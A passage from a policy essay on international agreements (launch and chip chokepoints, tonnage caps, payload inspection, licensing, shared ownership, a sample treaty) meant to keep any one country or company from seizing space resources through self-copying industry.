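The premise holds fairly well against a private company if its government is willing to act. Against a project that the US government supports, only the chip suppliers and China hold important chokepoints, and their leverage shrinks as the project builds up its stocks.

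### From prevention to seizure

Strengthening a chokepoint can make a seizure easier if its holder might attempt one. Suppose the allies of the United States, worried about secret seeds, agreed that an American agency should inspect and approve every heavy launch in the world. The agency could approve American cargo promptly and delay everyone else's by finding safety problems, without openly refusing a launch or firing an interceptor. If two equal seeds were ready to launch and each would double every year, delaying one by a year would give the other two-thirds of the combined industry, and delaying it by three years would give the other 89%.

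SpaceX could do the same commercially by launching its own cargo first and telling rivals that its rockets are fully booked. It already recognises that some governments may avoid its satellite services for fear that access will be restricted in a political dispute. Those governments have a reason to pay for their own rockets now, even expensive ones, because if they wait until they are refused launches, the race could end before their rockets are ready.

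Chip supply is less open to this kind of abuse because no single country controls all of it, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have no heavy rockets with which to exploit a rival's delay. Control of heavy launch is not divided this way, and dividing it would require the United States to give other countries a say over its launches while it still has the lead.

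## Agreements that could use the chokepoints

An agreement could give other countries a say over American launches even if the rockets stay where they are. The holders of chokepoints would accept limits on their own projects, let inspectors check those projects, and agree in advance on the consequences for anyone who breaks the limits. No such agreement exists for space resources, though governments have tried something similar with uranium, the seabed and Antarctica.

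### What governments are negotiating

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has a working group that is drafting principles for mining and other uses of space resources. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, gives the text as of July 2025. The principles would not be binding. They cover materials such as minerals, water and gases. A passage still in square brackets would expressly exclude orbits and solar energy, and sunlight is most of what a seizure would aim to capture.

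Delegates disagree about several other clauses. One declares that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Another would have states avoid destroying a celestial body, which would rule out dismantling an asteroid. One member wants states to consider setting up an international body to ensure compliance. A list of possible later topics includes an international system for licensing space mining and registering objects built in space from local materials. Such a register could track copies that a factory makes of itself.

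Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) lists benefit-sharing, the role of private companies and licensing among the points in dispute. The working group released another draft in October 2025, and delegates still had no common understanding on extraction, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). In April 2026, Freeland said the chairs would circulate a consolidated draft by early September and delegates would hold up to six more meetings, aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The committee works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a text.

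The Artemis Accords are growing faster. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had brought the number of signatories to 76 by late September 2026 (Dooren, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*, 2026), and Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). But the Accords do not amend the Outer Space Treaty or create an enforcement body (Space Daily, *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967*, 2026). They also accept extraction without limiting its scale. Their main value here may be their membership. China has not signed, but the United States has, and so have three of the four main foreign chip suppliers, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

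### Capping tonnage

The simplest limit would be a yearly cap on the tonnes each country may send beyond Earth orbit. Telescopes and radar can detect the departures, and inspectors at the launch pad could weigh the cargo. If a country exceeded its cap, the others could refuse to launch for it or to sell it chips until it had left an equal tonnage of its later caps unused.

A cap could not stop a seed without also ending human missions to the Moon, because the smallest design in the earlier table weighs 12 tonnes, less than a fuelled Apollo lunar lander. A cap would work better on later supplies, but it would have to shrink as closure improved and the industry needed fewer imports.

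Governments have agreed to a production cap before. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention treats minerals on the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" and puts them under an International Seabed Authority. The convention originally limited how much nickel companies could take from the seabed, partly to protect countries with mines on land. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the limit and other terms, and a 1994 agreement dropped it before anyone had mined the seabed commercially.

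### Inspecting payloads before launch

In 1987 the Soviet Union proposed international inspection of everything any country launched into space. Western delegates thought the proposal was aimed largely at "Star Wars", the American missile defence programme (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches*). American officials questioned whether the offer was serious (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Propose Monitors for All Space Launches*).

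The following March, the Soviet Union's *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988) filled in the details:

- Before every launch, the launching country would tell an International Space Inspectorate the time, place, type of rocket and planned orbit, and describe the payload in general terms.
- Permanent teams near all launch sites would examine each payload before workers mounted it on the rocket. Inspectors could also visit agreed factories, laboratories and storage sites.
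- If a country suspected a secret launch, it could ask for an explanation, which the Inspectorate would request within 24 hours. If the answer didn't satisfy the country, the Inspectorate could send a team to the launch site and to the places where parts of the rocket had landed.
- A council of all member states would oversee the Inspectorate and elect its head for five years.

The plan exempted ballistic missiles that put nothing into orbit. Each host country had to approve the inspectors stationed on its territory, so it could reject the best ones. The text left many numbers blank, including the size of the inspection teams, and set no penalty for a breach. Countries never adopted it.

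The Soviet plan could still serve as a model if inspectors looked for mining and manufacturing equipment as well as weapons. Excavators, furnaces and metal printers are bulky and easy to recognise, though a legitimate lunar base would need some of them. Inspecting every launch, as the plan proposed, is better than sampling. If three cargo flights carried a seed and inspectors checked a random quarter of all flights, they would miss all three 42% of the time (0.75³). Checking every launch would be less work than it sounds, because more than a third of the launches in 2025 carried nearly identical Starlink satellites.

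Inspectors at the launch pad can't see what a payload does in orbit. UNIDIR's *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, covers both the Inspectorate and PAXSAT, a Canadian concept for satellites that would examine other satellites in orbit. The two would work well together because a PAXSAT satellite could check whether an object matched its description at launch.

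### Licensing self-copying equipment

An agreement could require a licence for machines that copy themselves, wherever they operate. Licensing each machine separately would be hard, because a printer, a furnace and an excavator are each harmless and can copy themselves only as a group. It would be easier to license the whole site once its closure (the share of its new equipment that it makes itself) passed some level, such as 90%. Inspectors could estimate closure by weighing the imports at the pad and comparing them with the new equipment on the site. Spacecraft orbiting the Moon already take pictures sharp enough to show machines about half a metre across, but a site inside an asteroid would be much harder to check.

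In 1946, an American committee had to draw a similar line for atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked a group of consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent an atomic arms race. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear plants that rival governments owned. They proposed that an international authority control uranium from the mine onwards and run every "dangerous" plant, while countries could do safe work under licence. The plants would be spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would be warned and still have plants on theirs.

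The plan failed within a year. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the UN, added a term that no country could veto punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, but the plan let the United States keep them until the controls were working. The United States and Britain had also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in its own territory and in central Europe to test a bomb in 1949.

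The idea of a dangerous step is still useful for a space industry. That step is probably making chips, because electronics are likely to be the last parts that come from Earth. A licence could let an operator make oxygen, metal and solar panels but forbid a chip factory. The industry could then grow a great deal while still depending on suppliers on Earth. An operator that broke the terms would lose its deliveries of parts, but this penalty would work only if the licence had kept the operator from becoming self-sufficient.

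### Guaranteed access and shared ownership

The country with the most rockets could promise launches to everyone who accepted the same limits. It might reserve 10% of its capacity for them at cost and let auditors check the prices and the queue. At 1,000 Starship flights a year, the reserve would be 100 flights, which would cost about $1.4 billion in total if each ship and booster flew ten times.

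If the leader broke its promise, its customers would have nowhere else to buy launches. The American launch policy of 1972 was also a promise, and a condition attached to it helped bring about Ariane. The Acheson-Lilienthal idea of spreading nuclear plants among countries suggests a remedy. Some of the ships, along with a pad and a propellant plant, could be based in French Guiana or Japan under local control. If the United States then stopped selling launches, the other countries could fly those ships until they wore out.

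Shared ownership would go further. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements, with the American company Comsat holding 61% of it. Members' votes depended on their investment. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied investment to use of the network and limited any one member to 40% of the votes. A consortium that owned a lunar industry could use similar rules and have engineers from each member watch the same data. Major commands to the machines could also require codes from several members. A member that tried to take over would then have to rebuild the control system, and it would lose its share in the meantime.

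Intelsat also shows that members can use such a consortium against outsiders. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, and the United States restricted the Symphonie satellites partly to protect Intelsat's position. A space consortium without China could itself become the bloc that seizes space resources.

### Making chip supply depend on compliance

The countries that supply AI chips could refuse to sell to any country that kept inspectors away from its launches. Nuclear exporters already do something like this. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally required countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities before buying reactors or fuel. The group made an exception for India in 2008 after the United States lobbied for it, so a powerful member can secure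 an exception for a country it favours.

A refusal to sell has no effect on chips that the buyer already has. Researchers in compute governance have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews a digital licence. If every advanced chip in space needed a new code each month, a stockpile would be worth little. However, space agencies would worry about hackers and lost signals, and an owner might find a way to disable the lock. No government would want a foreign company to be able to switch off its lunar base, so the agreement might require two or three suppliers to act together to do so.

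| Design | What it limits | Who checks | On breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage cap | Cargo sent beyond Earth orbit | Trackers, and inspectors with scales | Smaller cap or refused launches | A seed is very light |
| Payload inspection | Types of equipment launched | Teams at every pad | The launch does not go ahead | The host controls the pad |
| Licences for self-copying equipment | Closure, or chip factories in space | Inspectors and orbiting cameras | Deliveries of parts stop | Hard to see inside an asteroid |
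| Guaranteed launch access | The leader's power to exclude | Auditors | Others use ships based abroad | Those ships wear out |
| Shared ownership | Any one member's control | The co-owners | Loss of shares and command codes | May exclude rivals |
| Conditional chip supply | New chips for countries that break the rules | Exporting governments | Sales or digital licences stop | Retaliation and old stocks |

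### When the limits should start and stop

In *How to make the future better* (August 2025), MacAskill suggests delaying the large-scale use of space resources until people have had time to decide how to share them. The restrictions might be bans on certain types or amounts of resource, a requirement for multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses resources, non-binding deals like the Artemis Accords, or widespread norms. They might cover the number of objects sent into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or travel beyond it. In a shorter piece, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill also suggests getting countries to agree that the Outer Space Treaty already forbids grabbing resources in practice, or designing a replacement in case the present system breaks down. MacAskill presents these as ideas for further work and warns that many could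 be misguided.

The limits could take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an explosion in AI capabilities or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A trigger makes the agreement easier to sign, because countries that think rapid expansion into space is science fiction expect the limits never to take effect.

The 1% trigger would need a careful definition. The space economy was already worth about half a percent of world output in 2025, mostly because of satellites and services that depend on them, so orbital data centres could set off the trigger even if no one had mined an asteroid. A seed that spent ten years copying itself, however, would sell nothing and barely appear in the figures. A trigger based on energy use would come too late. One percent of the power humanity uses is about 200 gigawatts, which would take some 3.5 million tonnes of solar panels at the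 earlier figure of 17.6 kg per kilowatt. An industry of that size importing 1,000 tonnes a year would already have about 99.7% closure. A better trigger would be the total mass of mining and manufacturing equipment beyond Earth, because that mass grows as a seed copies itself.

Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement makes the natural resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system beyond Earth the common heritage of mankind. Members promise to set up an international regime when exploitation of those resources "is about to become feasible", but the agreement doesn't define when that is. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not. But two members have something a space project might need, since the Netherlands has ASML and Kazakhstan owns Baikonur.

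MacAskill also wants new laws and institutions to expire unless governments renew them. They could run for a fixed number of years or until computers had done a set amount of work, so they would expire sooner if AI sped everything up. MacAskill's example is Intelsat. Talks on permanent terms began five years after its interim agreements, and MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

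The Antarctic mining ban works the other way round. Governments agreed in 1988 on a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France turned against it, and in 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's voting members banned mining altogether. Any of them can ask for a conference to review the ban from 2048, but they can't lift it without binding rules for mining to replace it. The ban has held, but it has faced little pressure because nobody knows how to mine there at a profit.

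The choice affects who has more bargaining power when the term ends. If limits lapse unless everyone renews them, a leader can stall until they expire. Having them continue by default prevents this, but gives a leader that expects to outgrow them more reason not to sign.

### A sample agreement

Suppose the United States, China, Europe, India and Japan sign an agreement, and the Netherlands and South Korea write its penalties into their export laws. Taiwan would have to do the same separately, because China would not accept it as a party. The terms are:

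- *Threshold.* Each of the five may have up to 10,000 tonnes of mining, refining and manufacturing equipment beyond Earth. Anyone who wants to exceed that, or to make chips in space, needs the consent of four of the five.
- *Inspection.* Inspectors open and weigh every cargo going beyond Earth orbit. Operators report each month how much equipment they have built and may keep only three months' supply of imported parts in space.
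- *Breach.* If inspectors report a breach, or an operator turns them away, launches and chip exports for that operator stop 30 days later unless four of the five vote to continue them.
- *Expiry.* The limits lapse after ten years. Talks on what comes next begin after five years, or sooner if any member's industry starts doubling in less than six months.

With 10,000 tonnes of the solar panels, a member could generate about 570 megawatts, as much as a fairly large power station. That would allow bases, telescopes and propellant plants, but the member would still have to double its capacity many times to take a controlling share of the Sun's output.

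The penalty is automatic because governments can spend months or years deciding. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts its judges' rulings unless every member objects. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. The agreement would therefore need a rule that inspectors stay in office until someone replaces them.

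To test the timing condition, suppose a member's industry has reached 10,000 tonnes, doubles every year and has 99% closure. The member decides to ignore the limit and secretly starts building a plant to make the missing 1%, a project that takes 24 months. That plant is both its substitute and its last step to self-sufficiency, so the condition's two deadlines are the same. The values for *bite* in the table come from the growth formula in the section on closure and are rounded to whole months.

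| Case | Notice | Agree | Bite | Parts run out in month | Makes its own in month | Months of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, 100 t of stored parts | 12 | 9 | 11 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| Sample agreement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 24 | 19 |
| Inspectors missed a store, so it has 100 t | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| AI triples the speed of growth and engineering | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The member flies up another 300 t from its own pads | 1 | 1 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

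The agreement meets the condition in the middle three cases, even if engineering is much faster. Most of the gain comes from deciding on the penalty in advance and limiting the store.

The last row is the holder problem again. A country with its own rockets and pads could stockpile parts on Earth, expel the inspectors and keep launching. Three hundred tonnes is only two Starship loads of cargo. The agreement would still cut off that country's supply of new chips, and it would give everyone else a clear early warning and the freedom to exceed the limit too. Chips that need a monthly code would change the result, because the stockpile would stop being useful within weeks. Basing some ships abroad would help other countries catch up but would not stop the launches.

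### Why a leader might sign

MacAskill argues that even a country that expects to win everything has reason to accept a limit, because a guaranteed 80% of a very large pool of resources is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average amount is the same, but the guaranteed share removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

The case for a deal looks stronger given how much energy space offers. Suppose a government values each tenfold increase in its resources equally. Space offers about two billion times the energy that Earth receives, or 9.3 tenfold increases. Half of that is one billion times, or 9 tenfold increases. If the loser of a race is left with only as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the government should take a guaranteed half unless it is more than 97% sure of winning everything.

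A government that wants to dominate its rivals would reason differently. If it cares only about its share, 60% confidence of winning is enough to make racing more attractive than a guaranteed half. So the leader's willingness to sign depends on whether it wants space resources for their uses or for power over others. It also depends on what the chip suppliers would do if it refused.

MacAskill offers two further reasons. People already at the top politically would not want to gamble on a new world order, and rivals would probably discover cheating quickly. Countries could then each show restraint as long as the others do, as in a repeated game. This works only if cheating gains a country little, because a country that wins outright no longer needs the others to cooperate. Under the sample agreement, an industry that doubles every year would grow by 12% in the two months before the penalty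 starts. That is probably small enough, but an industry that doubles every four months would grow by 41%.

The American government might also want limits on its own companies. A president who worries that SpaceX could become too powerful would find it easier to restrain the company if Chinese firms had to obey the same rules.

### Military secrets and present advantages

The United States and China would both refuse to let foreigners look inside their spy satellites. The sample agreement avoids most of this problem by requiring inspections only for cargo going beyond Earth orbit, since most military satellites stay in Earth orbit. But a country could launch a seed disguised as a secret satellite and send it to the Moon later. Trackers on the ground would see it leave Earth orbit, and the agreement could count any uninspected departure as a breach.

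Inspectors can also check a sealed object without learning everything about it. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and X-rayed large missile canisters leaving the plant to make sure they did not hold the banned type. Soviet inspectors did a similar job at a factory in Utah. A scanner that showed only whether a container held a furnace or a metal printer would reveal less than opening it.

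Another objection, that a cap freezes present advantages, holds if countries receive shares in proportion to what they already launch, since the United States would get about four-fifths. An equal cap would let a rival catch up. If the leader's industry is eight times as large as its rival's and both double every year, the leader has to stop at 10,000 tonnes and the rival reaches the same level three years later. The two would then be level when the limit expires, which gives the leader a good reason to dislike it.

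Countries with no space programme would gain nothing from this unless the agreement reserved something for them. Under the seabed regime, a company that applies to explore for certain minerals generally proposes an area large enough for two mines, and the International Seabed Authority reserves half for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

### Whether the rules would survive advanced AI

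Rules written now may look foolish once AI can design machines that nobody has thought of, and governments might ignore them once the resources are worth taking. The seabed regime is a worrying precedent. The United States never joined it, though its rules seemed acceptable to almost every other country while seabed mining was unprofitable. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed without the International Seabed Authority's approval.

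Waiting for better AI before writing rules also carries a risk. MacAskill expects widespread space settlement to happen perhaps a few years after people realise it is coming. AI might by then be able to draft an excellent treaty quickly, but whoever was ahead would have less reason to sign it. An early agreement could set defaults for later talks, even if every number in it changed. Limits on mass and imports should also stay useful for longer than lists of forbidden machines, because any new design will still have mass.

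In *Global Space Futures*, Pace (2023), a space policy specialist at George Washington University, considers a new agreement between states "unlikely" because relations with China and Russia have deteriorated and activities in space have become so diverse. But Pace does not rule one out, since the Cold War produced several space treaties, including the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Pace also thinks that an American attempt to dominate all space activities by technical means would provoke a response that left the United States no safer.

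A treaty would also face trouble in Washington, because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Not all of the designs require a treaty. The missile control regime works through its members' own export rules, and the chip suppliers could adopt a common policy in the same way. Four governments could start such a policy, but any of them could leave as easily as it joined.

### A bargain between the United States and China

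Chinese AI companies still want American chips, and American manufacturers still need Chinese rare earths. China also wants to be sure that American interceptors will never block its launches, while the United States wants to be sure that Chinese rockets aren't secretly carrying a seed. In one possible deal, both countries would accept the same limit on equipment beyond Earth and admit inspectors to the launch sites at Wenchang and Starbase. China would guarantee rare earth supplies, and the United States would allow more chip sales and promise not to interfere with inspected cargo.

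MacAskill proposes a related bargain over advanced AI. If the United States could credibly promise to share power and benefits and to respect China's sovereignty, and both countries could verify compliance, China might let the United States lead rather than risk losing a race. In space, an equal cap would let China catch up, so it would not have to accept a permanent American lead.

The exchange becomes harder to arrange as each side finds substitutes. By the early 2030s China may have its own EUV machines and a rocket the size of Starship, and the United States may need fewer Chinese rare earths. More chip sales would also speed up China's AI development, which many in Washington would consider too great a concession. Under the 2011 law that bars NASA from working directly with China, diplomats could still negotiate, but NASA's engineers would need special permission to help with inspections.

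Waiting has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal and neither had much to gain from trading with the other. China might likewise get better terms once it has reusable heavy rockets. But a missile race leaves both sides able to bargain later, whereas a seven-year wait in space could give the leader seven doublings. The 1967 treaty may be the better model, because the two powers agreed two years before anyone landed on the Moon that neither could claim it.
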